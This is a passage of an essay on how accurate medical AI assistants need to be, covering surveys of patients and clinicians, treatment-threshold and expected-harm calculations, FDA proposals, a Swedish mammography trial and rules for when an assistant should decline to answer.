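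Interviews with Swedish women help explain the gap. For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where an AI was already reading mammograms alongside two radiologists. The women forgave radiologists more readily because they saw making mistakes as human. Most expected technology in health care to make no mistakes, and one said "it should be a hundred percent". A few thought that neither people nor AI could be right every time. The participants had high trust in health care, and 47 of the 63 women invited did not take part.

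Most specialists in one survey also wanted AI to perform better than the average specialist. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) covered 632 eye doctors, skin doctors, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand in 2019. Of these, 64.1% wanted this standard for AI used in screening, and 80.1% wanted it for AI that supports a specialist's own diagnosis. Response rates were between 5% and 20%, depending on the specialty.

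There is reason to demand more of AI when a specialist will check its answer than when it is used for screening. A specialist gains little from advice that is worse than her own judgment, and the chest X-ray experiment with sham AI results showed that wrong advice can make her judgment worse. Screening often reaches people who would otherwise see no specialist, so even an AI with average performance could help them.

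*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 122 Australian dermatologists. About 52% wanted AI that supports diagnosis to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, a standard that almost every dermatologist in Australia would fail. In an earlier survey, 63% of 97 dermatologists wanted this, but the samples are small enough that the drop could be due to chance.

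### Choosing between imperfect visits

People give different answers when they have to trade accuracy against something else. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person made six choices between two visits, which varied in how good the AI was, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the AI and what data its developers had trained it on.

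Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner (GP), one that was as good as a GP raised the chance of choosing a visit by 19.1 percentage points, one that matched a specialist by 24.8 points, and one that beat a specialist by 32.5 points. Reaching a GP's level therefore mattered more than all further improvement. People preferred better AI, but these figures don't suggest that they required it to outperform doctors.

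A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, about as much as AI performing at a GP's level and less than AI performing at a specialist's level. The headline of the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* makes the doctor sound more essential than these results suggest. Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the results can't show how many people would have preferred a visit without it.

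Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of a British eye charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of having a retinal scan assessed by a human or an AI, with error rates of 5%, 10% or 20%. The 181 people who finished the task cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. Whether a human or an AI read the scan first hardly affected their rankings, and an AI checker was almost as welcome as a human one.

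Their average scores imply that they would prefer a 20% error rate with a check to a 5% error rate without one. That could be sensible if they took 20% to be the rate before checking. But even a checker who never changed a correct result to a wrong one would have to catch at least 75% of the errors to bring the rate down to 5%, and many of the clinicians in the experiments on checking caught far fewer.

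These participants chose to take part, and half of those who started did not finish. Still, their answers differ strikingly from those in Copenhagen. Asking for one limit for people and another for AI makes respondents likely to give two different numbers. Ranking whole packages of care makes them decide how much the difference matters to them, and it mattered very little to this group.

### The parity argument

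Surveys can't settle whether a stricter limit is right. The simplest case for treating AI and clinicians alike is the parity argument:

1. What matters about a clinical error is the harm it does to patients.
2. An AI's error harms a patient as much as the same error by a clinician.
3. So if an AI and a clinician make errors equally often, their error rates are equally acceptable.

It is hard to deny that a missed heart attack is equally dangerous whether a clinician or an AI misses it. But the conclusion that equal error rates are equally acceptable also assumes that AI and clinicians make the same kinds of error, spread over patients in the same way and caught equally often. Most of the serious objections challenge that assumption.

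An AI can make more errors than clinicians and still lead to fewer deaths. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) gives an invented example about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which every hour of delay raises the risk of death. Clinicians judge 90 of 100 patients correctly, miss five cases and raise five false alarms. Fifteen patients die: the five they missed and ten they diagnosed too late. An AI makes twice as many errors, missing ten cases and raising ten false alarms, but it gives its warning hours earlier. None of the patients it catches die, so at most ten patients die.

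The example depends on treatment being fairly safe, since using the AI also means treating more people who don't have sepsis. Mainz and colleagues similarly argue that a slightly less accurate AI may be acceptable if it frees money that does more good elsewhere, though they recognize that many people would refuse to sacrifice some patients' lives to relieve others' minor complaints.

They also say the AI should have to match the best clinician reasonably available, usually whoever would have made the decision otherwise. This standard is more lenient than that of the dermatologists who wanted AI to match the best of their profession, because the best dermatologist in Australia can't see every patient.

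### Errors that look right, and errors that look absurd

The number of errors that reach patients depends partly on checking, and people may catch fewer of an AI's errors than a colleague's. A junior doctor who is guessing may hesitate, whereas a language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that clinicians who mistake such explanations for the real reasons behind a tool's answers may believe they understand the tool when they don't.

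Suppose a junior doctor and an AI each make errors in 5% of cases, and a senior doctor catches 60% of the junior's errors but only 30% of the AI's. Errors then reach 2% of the junior's patients and 3.5% of the AI's. To be as safe as the junior, the AI could err in no more than about 2.9% of cases. The parity argument is about harm to patients, so anyone who accepts it should accept this stricter limit. By the same reasoning, an AI could have a more lenient limit where its errors are easier to catch, as they seem to have been for the radiologists in Moscow.

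*Trustworthy AI*, a philosophy paper, raises the opposite worry, about errors that no sensible person would make. In a famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. The paper also describes a hypothetical cancer doctor who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI that is right in 990. If they disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy, *Trustworthy AI* argues, the AI's better record isn't enough to settle whom to believe, because counting errors leaves out how far wrong each one is.

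The possibility of absurd errors is a good reason to count severity as well as frequency, since ten wild errors can do more harm than 50 near misses. It is a weaker reason for a stricter limit where a clinician reads the output, because she is more likely to notice an absurd answer than a plausible one. Absurd errors are most dangerous when nobody checks the output. The paper also considers allowing only models whose errors are not too strange, but notes that this would almost certainly exclude some of the more accurate ones.

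### The same fault in every hospital

Two of the women in Stockholm raised what may be the best objection to letting AI err as often as clinicians do. A radiologist who misses a few cancers affects a few patients, but an AI could make the same mistake everywhere it is used.

Suppose a software update adds one percentage point to an AI assistant's error rate, and nobody notices for three months. If the assistant handles a million patients a year, it will make about 2,500 extra errors in that time. A doctor whose error rate rises by the same amount and who sees 1,000 patients in three months will make ten extra errors. Second opinions also help less when every hospital uses the same system, because a patient who gets a wrong answer at one hospital will probably get the same answer at the next.

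However, a million patients divided among many doctors would suffer just as many errors if the doctors' average rate also rose by one point. Doctors rarely all get worse in the same week, though. Across thousands of them, good and bad habits partly cancel out, and the overall rate stays fairly steady. An assistant's rate can jump for everyone at once, so a measurement from last year gives less assurance about its current rate.

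Shared faults are also easier to repair. Once somebody finds one, a single update can fix it in every hospital, whereas thousands of doctors would need retraining. Lenskjold and colleagues note that approved AI devices are usually "locked", so they give the same answer on day 100 as on day one. Locking stops a device from learning from its mistakes, but it also prevents unannounced updates from suddenly making it worse.

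The objection therefore justifies a safety margin, whose size should depend on how quickly someone would notice a fault. A hospital that checks a sample of outputs against the correct answers every week needs a smaller margin than one that tested the assistant only once, before buying it. Introducing each update in a few clinics first would also limit the damage from a fault.

### Whose errors, and who answers for them

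An AI can match doctors' average error rate and still be much worse for one group of patients. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10% of patients in every group. An AI also misdiagnoses 10% overall, but its rate is 8% for 900 patients with light skin and 28% for 100 patients with dark skin. Both make 100 errors, but patients with dark skin are nearly three times as likely to be misdiagnosed by the AI as by doctors. Someone who cares only about total harm would have no reason to object, but most people would object, which suggests that the first premise leaves out fairness.

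*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) replies that clinicians are biased too, and that existing safeguards probably do little about their bias. It adds that clinicians are more likely to act on their own biased judgments than on an algorithm's, because people tend to distrust algorithms. That last claim looks doubtful for language models, since wrong advice from ChatGPT misled even trained physicians in the Pakistan trial.

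A better reply is to compare the AI with clinicians within each group. In the example, the hospital could use the AI only for patients with light skin, for whom it is slightly better than the doctors, until it improves for the others. This requires error rates for each group, which buyers have to ask for. Bracic and colleagues found that people preferred an AI trained on representative data. But they were no less willing to choose one trained mostly on data from wealthy white men than one they had no information about, perhaps because they assumed the worst when told nothing.

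The remaining objection is that nobody is accountable for an AI's mistakes. *Trustworthy AI* argues that some of these mistakes are so hard to foresee that they can cause harm for which no one is to blame. Patients seem to want a person in charge. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed.

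Having someone to blame doesn't make an injury less severe, but it can prevent the next one, since doctors who fear losing their licence have a reason to be careful. Developers have reasons too, because they can lose lawsuits and customers. If those pressures are too weak, the remedy is to strengthen them or to compensate patients without having to find a culprit. Requiring fewer errors leaves the patients who suffer the remaining ones with nobody to turn to. (The law on this is a separate matter.)

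### The cost of holding out for 95%

The strongest argument against a stricter standard is that more emergencies can be missed while a clinic waits for an AI that meets it. Suppose the assistant that catches 90% of chest pain emergencies would perform as well on real calls. A clinic with 1,000 calls a month turns it down because the physicians in the survey wanted 95%, and waits two years for a better one. The nurse misses eight emergencies a month, while the assistant would have missed five. Over the two years, 72 more people with emergencies are told to stay at home than if the clinic had used the assistant.

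One defence of strict limits is that they push developers to improve. In this example, an assistant that meets the physicians' limit would miss 2.5 fewer emergencies a month than the rejected one. To make up for 72 missed emergencies, the strict limit would have to make the better assistant available about 29 months sooner. This is possible but seems unlikely, given how fast models have improved without such a limit.

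A better reason to require AI to err less than clinicians is uncertainty about how it will perform in practice. If the assistant scored 90% on written cases but catches only 80% of emergencies on real calls, it is worse than the nurse. A clinic can reasonably ask for a higher score when the evidence comes from exam questions or from the company selling the product. That extra margin should shrink as evidence from real patients comes in. The clinic could also use the assistant alongside the nurse for a few months, which would protect callers and produce that evidence.

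*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* takes a similar view of AI that helps decide when treatment has become pointless. It argues that inaccuracy and bias are not enough to rule out such AI, and that hospitals should weigh its risks against those of existing practice. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* goes further, arguing that patients can claim access to AI where it significantly improves their care. Neither argument justifies using an AI assistant merely because it is new or cheap.

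*We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (Rowe, 2026) argues that if possible errors disqualify AI, they should also disqualify the health service. Rowe puts diagnostic errors in primary care at 10% to 15%, far above the 2.4% of visits that Singh and colleagues estimated. AI compares less favorably if the lower figure is used, though counts of diagnostic errors leave out the harm done by delays and missed appointments.

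Some philosophers call it a "lethal prejudice" to choose an AI that doctors can understand over a more accurate one that they can't. An article reproduced in *Data over dialogue* (2025) answers that clinicians may not use a system they don't understand, however accurate it is. Similarly, an assistant whose error rate satisfies the parity argument won't save anyone if nurses ignore it, so a hospital may have to consider staff prejudice when it sets error limits, even if it doesn't share that prejudice.

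### Distrust, and what people actually use

Some resistance to AI has little to do with errors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician described either as using AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, or without any mention of AI. They found the physician less competent, trustworthy and empathic in all three AI versions. Even administrative use, which is unlikely to cause a missed diagnosis, made them less willing to book an appointment.

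Patients' distrust of AI can also outweigh accuracy. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes research by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis by a human provider and only 26% for one by an AI. Most preferred the human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. Patients are entitled to make that choice for themselves, but that doesn't mean a hospital should make it for everyone. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* gives the example of a homophobic society, where many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor still wouldn't be obliged to disclose being gay.

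One way to tell whether a demand on medical AI is justified or reflects mere distrust of machines is to ask whether it would also apply to people who made similar errors. If every nurse in the country followed the same protocol and it contained a mistake, the case for frequent checks and a safety margin would be just as strong. The same is true for a doctor whose errors were unusually convincing, or who did much worse with one group of patients.

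People are often more permissive in practice than in their stated views. Among the Australian dermatologists, 25% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer, but 43% had used AI for some clinical purpose, though most of those used it rarely. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* cites surveys in which 25% of British GPs used general-purpose AI tools in 2025 and 17% of Americans asked such tools about health at least monthly.

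Those tools may far exceed the error limits that people set in surveys. The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases* covers a 2026 study in which OpenAI's health chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, whereas the Swedish public wanted zero misses. The researchers designed the 60 written scenarios as a stress test, so the result isn't directly comparable with the nurse's 16%.

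Most people who use a chatbot have never seen its error rate, so their using it doesn't mean they accept that rate. Many may also have no better option that day. Rowe reports that one in seven people in the UK have turned to a chatbot instead of seeing a GP, and that a quarter of them did so because of waiting times. Their alternative was to wait for an appointment without advice, so a chatbot could be less accurate than a GP and still leave them better off. It could also leave them worse off, if someone having a heart attack stayed at home on its advice when worry alone would have sent them to hospital.

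## Working out a tolerable rate from the harm errors cause

A limit on errors can also be calculated by weighing the harm an assistant's errors would do against the harm patients would suffer without it. Doctors have made similar calculations for decades when deciding whom to treat and whom to test, and have almost never concluded that they should avoid every error.

### Treating 19 healthy people for each sick one

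Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous infection and has no further test to order. If she treats everyone who might have it, the drug will harm some people who were never ill, but if she waits until she is certain, some patients will die untreated. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely an infection must be to justify treatment. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* dates their treatment threshold to 1975, and they extended the idea to testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

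Let p be the chance that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment does as much good as harm when

p × B = (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the threshold:

treatment threshold = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Suppose treating 100 people with the infection prevents 19 deaths, and treating 100 people without it causes one. B is 19 times H, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among 2,000 patients who each have a 5% chance of the infection, 100 have it and the drug saves 19 of them, but it also kills 19 of the other 1,900. Above 5%, treatment saves more people than it kills. A doctor who treats every patient with a 6% chance of infection is therefore making the right decision each time, even though 94 in 100 of them don't need the drug.

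If a test is available, the doctor has three options: send the patient home, test, or treat without testing. Testing has its own costs, because it can injure people directly (call this harm T) and its false alarms lead to needless treatment. The chance of disease above which a test is worth doing is

testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × H + T) / ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)

With the same drug and a harmless test that has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the testing threshold is a 0.6% chance of disease. If the test kills one patient in 400, the threshold rises to 2%. Below that, testing kills more people than it saves, so the doctor should not test, knowing that up to one in 50 of these patients is sick and will go undiagnosed. Above about 23%, she should treat without testing, because the test would wrongly clear too many sick patients.

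Doctors often use thresholds very different from the formula's. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when doctors treat suspected tuberculosis. The formula generally gives a threshold of 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The physicians' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the risks in their heads.

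De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors consider a death caused by needless treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. In a Rwandan study, including regret and cost in the formula raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. But in a larger study from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, doing so lowered it from 2.9% to 2.0%, so regret can't be the whole explanation. The doctors may also have had good reasons that the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of staff to supervise months of treatment.

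### Half of them would accept one in a thousand

With chest pain, doctors depart from the calculation in the opposite direction. *Clinical decision aids for chest pain in the emergency department* (Alley and Mahler, 2015) describes a calculation by Jeffrey Kline and colleagues that put the testing threshold for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, at 2%. Kline's group used a similar figure for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Yet the miss rate researchers most often call acceptable for acute coronary syndrome is below 1%. People often cite a survey of clinicians, *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013), for a limit of about 1%.

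In 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians recommended accepting a 1% to 2% risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days of sending a patient home, but many clinicians are not comfortable with a risk that high. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, polled attendees at an online emergency medicine conference. Only 126 of the 2,187 online attendees responded, so they may not be typical. Half of the respondents would accept a risk of no more than 0.1%, and only 31% were comfortable with 1% to 2%. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, had asked the same question at the 2018 conference and received nearly the same answers.

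A limit of 0.1% is stricter than the usual tools can meet, so a doctor who insisted on it could not rely on them to send anyone home. Patients rated low-risk by the HEART score, a common checklist, still have a 0.8% to 1.7% risk of a cardiac event in the following weeks, and a version with two blood tests lowers this to 0.4%. Keeping patients in hospital also carries risk, since about 4% of American inpatients catch an infection there. If 1,000 people with a 0.4% risk stayed in hospital, four would have a cardiac event, which the stay might not prevent, and at the average rate 40 would catch an infection. The real number of infections would be lower because these patients are healthier than the average inpatient and leave sooner, but it would have to be far lower to justify admitting them all.

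Samuels and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits explains much of the caution. They also point out that "missed" suggests bad practice, and that in one large study 58% of these cardiac events were procedures to reopen arteries, not heart attacks or deaths. Doctors treating tuberculosis and those treating chest pain may both be giving extra weight to the harm they expect to be blamed for. People who name a limit for AI without working it out could easily do the same.

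An accepted miss rate is also more lenient than it sounds, because it is a share of the patients sent home, not of those with the disease. Alley and Mahler describe a North American test of a chest pain protocol called ADAPT, which classed 551 patients as low risk. Five of them had a cardiac event within 30 days, a miss rate of 0.9%, but those five were 16% of all the patients who had an event. Similarly, the assistant on the hypothetical chest pain line leaves 765 callers at home, and five of them (0.65%) have an emergency. It would meet a 1% limit on misses even though it misses one emergency in ten.

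### Fewer errors, more harm

To apply the same reasoning to an assistant, someone has to add up the harm from each type of error:

expected harm = sum over error types of (frequency × chance of escaping notice × severity)

The total then needs comparing with the harm from the care patients would otherwise get.

Suppose assistant A makes errors in 2% of its answers, and 5% of those errors are severe. Assistant B makes errors in 1% of its answers, but 20% of its errors are severe. In 1,000 answers, A makes 20 errors, one severe, while B makes ten, two severe. A buyer who compared only error rates would choose B and get twice as many severe errors.

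Checking by clinicians can reverse which system is safer. If a clinician catches half of A's severe errors but 90% of B's, because B's are more obvious, patients will face 0.5 severe errors per 1,000 answers from A and 0.2 from B.

Minor errors also cause harm. If nobody checks the answers and a severe error is as bad as s minor ones, A's total harm is s + 19 and B's is 2s + 8. The totals are equal when s is 11, so A is better for someone who thinks a severe error is as bad as 100 minor ones, and B is better for someone who thinks it is as bad as five.

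Weighting errors by severity changes how options rank only when the share of severe errors differs between them. In the radiology test of 34 models, that share stayed nearly the same regardless of what help the models had, so ranking the kinds of help by total errors would rarely have misled a buyer. The share varies more between types of error. Asgari and colleagues found that confabulations in GPT-4's notes were far more likely than omissions to be major. A hospital therefore needs the full calculation more when it compares an assistant that invents things with one that leaves things out.

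### A note, a dose and a phone call

If an assistant should do no more serious harm than present care, the formula can be turned around to give a ceiling on its errors:

ceiling = serious harm under present care / (share of errors that would do serious harm × chance of escaping notice)

The table applies this to three uses. Every number in the middle three columns is an assumption, chosen to show how the method works.

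| Use | Serious harms per 1,000 uses under present care (assumed) | Share of the assistant's errors that do serious harm if nobody catches them (assumed) | Chance of escaping notice (assumed) | Ceiling: errors per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of a note | 5 | 0.2% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Drug dose | 0.2 | 5% | 40% | 10 |
| Triage, instead of a nurse | 2 | 25% | 100% | 8 |
| Triage, instead of no advice | 5 | 25% | 100% | 20 |

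Asgari and colleagues cite an average of five errors and omissions in each clinical note that a person writes. The table uses an assumed rate of one serious harm per 1,000 of these errors, or five per 1,000 notes. It also uses the cautious assumption that each AI error is twice as likely to do harm, but assumes that the doctor catches half of them. An AI draft could then contain up to five errors, counting omissions, without doing more harm than a person's note. GPT-4's notes averaged 4.2 and would pass. If doctors caught only 15.8% of the errors, as the junior clinicians looking for hallucinations did, the limit would fall to three per note. GPT-4's average would then be too high, but one of its best set-ups, with 2.3, would still pass.

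A wrong dose is far more likely to injure someone than a wrong detail in a note, so the maximum tolerable error rate for doses is 1%. This assumes that a pharmacist or nurse catches 60% of dangerous doses. Without that check, the maximum would be 0.4%.

When an assistant advises callers by phone, an error means telling someone with an emergency to stay at home. The nurse described in the Swedish survey would miss eight emergencies in 1,000 calls if 50 of the callers had one. The table assumes that a quarter of missed emergencies end in serious harm. Nobody checks the assistant's answer, so it may miss no more emergencies than the nurse does. If callers would otherwise have had no advice, and 20 of the 50 would have stayed at home, the assistant may miss up to 20. False alarms need a separate limit.

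The error rate ceiling for a note is 500 times the ceiling for a dose. The two would still differ if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, so a single tolerable error rate for "medical AI" would be uselessly strict for notes or dangerously lax for doses. The ceilings only keep patients as safe as they are now, and they don't count any benefit from freeing doctors' time.

### What regulators ask for

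Regulators already judge medical devices by the likelihood and severity of the harm they could cause. ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, requires manufacturers to estimate both for each harm but leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. Asgari and colleagues adapted this approach for clinical notes. On their scale, an error is "minor" if it could cause a single brief injury, "major" if it could kill one patient, and "catastrophic" if it could kill several.

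Grids like this are easier to use than a sum of expected harm, because nobody has to say how many minor errors equal a death. But a grid usually rates each hazard separately, so twenty hazards could each fall in an acceptable square and together cause more harm than one hazard in an unacceptable square.

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which proposes a grid of its own. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes one axis as what the software does, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and the other as the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Lenz explains that the first axis stands in for the probability of harm, since more autonomy means less oversight. In the expected-harm formula, the grid covers the chance that an error escapes notice and the severity of the harm, while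 testing would have to supply the frequency of errors.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though both only give information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. Sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as harm. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able to recognize an error.

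DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes a relative standard, under which a device might have to perform at least as well as a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Depending on the intended use, the test could cover the device alone or the clinician and device together. A median clinician is a much lower bar than the best dermatologist in Australia, but someone still has to measure how often the median clinician is wrong, and reviewers often disagree about that.

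No regulator seems to have set a numerical limit on confabulation, and the FDA certainly hasn't. The web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is not guidance and does not convey what evidence the agency will expect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the paper doesn't say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring or which assistants count as devices. Formal policy could take years, as key guidance did after the agency's 2019 discussion paper on other medical AI. The new paper has drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

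The paper's decision not to give a number is defensible, because the highest tolerable error rates for a note and a dose are so far apart. Its failure to explain how a company should arrive at its own number is harder to defend. Lenz objects that the paper never explains how developers should set the requirements that would determine their pass marks, and argues that it should have addressed this before risk and testing.

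### 106,000 women in Sweden

Researchers can give the AI to some patients and not to others and compare their outcomes, rather than estimate the harm from errors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind in about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

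Gommers and colleagues also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial doesn't prove that AI reduced the number of these cancers, though it makes a large increase unlikely.

A trial like this needs none of the assumptions in the table. If radiologists ignored good advice or followed bad advice, the results include the consequences. Nobody had to decide whether a false mark on a mammogram was a confabulation or guess how many such marks the radiologists would notice.

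But the software in this trial does one narrow task, reading images, and missed cancers take time to appear. A company may replace the language model in a clinical assistant several times before a similar trial ends. Many of an assistant's errors also have no obvious outcome to count. If a note omits a penicillin allergy, the harm may come years later in another hospital, or never.

Trials suit some assistants better than others. On the chest pain line, a clinic could randomly assign callers to the nurse alone or to the nurse with the assistant, and follow each caller for a month. If the nurse alone missed eight emergencies per 1,000 calls and the nurse with the assistant missed three, about 3,400 callers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 calls a month, the trial would take around seven months.

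### Whose weights, and whose harm

Where outcome trials are impractical, a hospital has to rely on the expected-harm calculation, whose severity weights are value judgements. No experiment can settle whether a stroke is 11 times as bad as a needless night in hospital. Doshi, who set the weights for risky phrases by hand, recommends using the resulting score to compare models, not as a threshold for deployment.

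Patients disagree about weights too. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add the patient's own values to the treatment threshold. For someone who has had a blood clot and is deciding whether to keep taking a blood thinner, their formula is

threshold = V × harm of treatment / share of clots that treatment prevents

Here the threshold is the risk of another clot above which treatment is worthwhile, and V is how bad the patient considers a serious bleed compared with a clot. If the drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, a patient who considers a bleed and a clot equally bad should take it when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%. It is equally rational for a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad to take it only when the risk is above 5%.

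A doctor can ask a patient how they weigh bleeding against clots, but a hospital has to choose one assistant for everybody. It can check whether disagreement about how much worse a severe error is than a minor one would change its choice. Everyone who thinks a severe error is worse than 11 minor ones will make the same choice between assistants A and B, so a committee split between weights of 50 and 500 doesn't need to settle the difference. If its members' weights fall on both sides of 11, the committee should say so rather than hide the choice inside a score. Using a plain error rate doesn't avoid the judgement, because it treats every error as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

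Averages create another problem, because an assistant may help some people and harm others. Suppose half the callers to the chest pain line would otherwise have spoken to the nurse, who misses eight emergencies per 1,000 calls. The other half would have had no advice, and 20 per 1,000 would have stayed at home with an emergency. The average is 14 per 1,000. An assistant that misses 12 would reduce total harm, but every caller who lost access to the nurse would be worse off. The clinic could avoid this by keeping the nurse for those who can reach her and offering the assistant to the rest. If it dismissed the nurse to save money, the lower average could hide the harm to her callers.

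### 47,000 answers to compare two assistants

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, severe errors would be hard to count because they are rare. A makes one severe error per 1,000 answers and B makes two, and reviewers would need to grade about 23,500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Asgari and colleagues paid £5 to have a note reviewed, and at that price grading all 47,000 answers once would cost £235,000.

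Counting all errors takes much less data than counting only the serious ones. A run of 300 correct doses would be enough to show that the error rate is below the 1% ceiling. But that ceiling assumes that only 5% of wrong doses would do serious harm if nobody caught them. Checking that assumption takes far more data, because an assistant with a 1% error rate would have to suggest about 2,000 doses to produce one error that serious.

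Testers can save effort by concentrating on dangerous questions, since a few questions accounted for many of the high-risk errors in the radiology test. Such a test measures how well an assistant handles dangerous questions, but estimating how often it would make dangerous errors in practice also requires knowing how often clinicians and patients ask them.

Another option is to keep counting after the assistant is in use. In its paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests a single version of the software, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in lighter requirements before approval, but its point about versions is sound for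 assistants whose models change often. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

That reluctance is reasonable, because monitoring finds a rare error only after patients have encountered it. If an assistant answers a million questions a month and makes a severe error in one of every 1,000 answers, it will make about 33 severe errors a day until somebody notices and switches it off.

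## When an assistant should decline to answer

An assistant can make fewer errors without getting better at medicine if it declines the questions it would most likely get wrong. It might reply that it doesn't know, or pass the question to a clinician. Researchers call this abstention, and call the share of questions the assistant answers its coverage. An assistant with zero coverage never makes a mistake but is useless, so whoever sets it up needs a rule for when declining does more good than answering.

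### The break-even chance of error

Let B be the benefit of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one, and C the cost of declining, such as a longer wait for treatment. If an answer has a chance e of being wrong, giving it is worth (1 − e)B − eH on average, while declining is worth −C. The assistant should therefore answer when

(1 − e)B − eH ≥ −C

which rearranges to

e ≤ (B + C) / (B + H)

If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, and declining does neither harm nor good, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. This applies Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold to answers, with the highest acceptable chance of error being 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

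Now suppose the question concerns a patient who may have sepsis, and nobody else will call back for an hour. If that delay does as much harm as a right answer would do good, C equals B and the limit rises to 2B/20B, or 10%. It rises only because declining has become more harmful. If declining did as much harm as a wrong answer, the limit would be 100%, and the assistant should always give its best guess.

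C. K. Chow published this kind of "reject rule" in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters and can leave illegible ones to a person. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) lists Chow's paper among the works that formalized when a system should abstain or defer to a human expert.

### 700 answers out of 1,000

The limit applies to the riskiest answer given, so the assistant's average error rate will be lower. The table shows what happens as the assistant accepts more risk on 1,000 hypothetical questions, of which 400 have a 1% chance of a wrong answer, 300 have 4%, 150 have 10%, 100 have 30% and 50 have 60%. The last two columns add up the benefits and harms, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −19.

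| Riskiest answer given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Average error rate | Net benefit if declining is free | Net benefit if declining costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 320 | −280 |
| 4% | 70% | 16 | 2.3% | 380 | 80 |
| 10% | 85% | 31 | 3.6% | 230 | 80 |
| 30% | 95% | 61 | 6.4% | −270 | −320 |
| 60% | 100% | 91 | 9.1% | −820 | −820 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the average error rate against coverage. If declining does no harm, patients do best when the assistant answers 700 questions, as the 5% limit implies. The average error rate is then 2.3%, less than half the limit. If declining harms patients as much as a right answer helps them, answering the questions with a 10% chance of error is no better or worse for them than declining.

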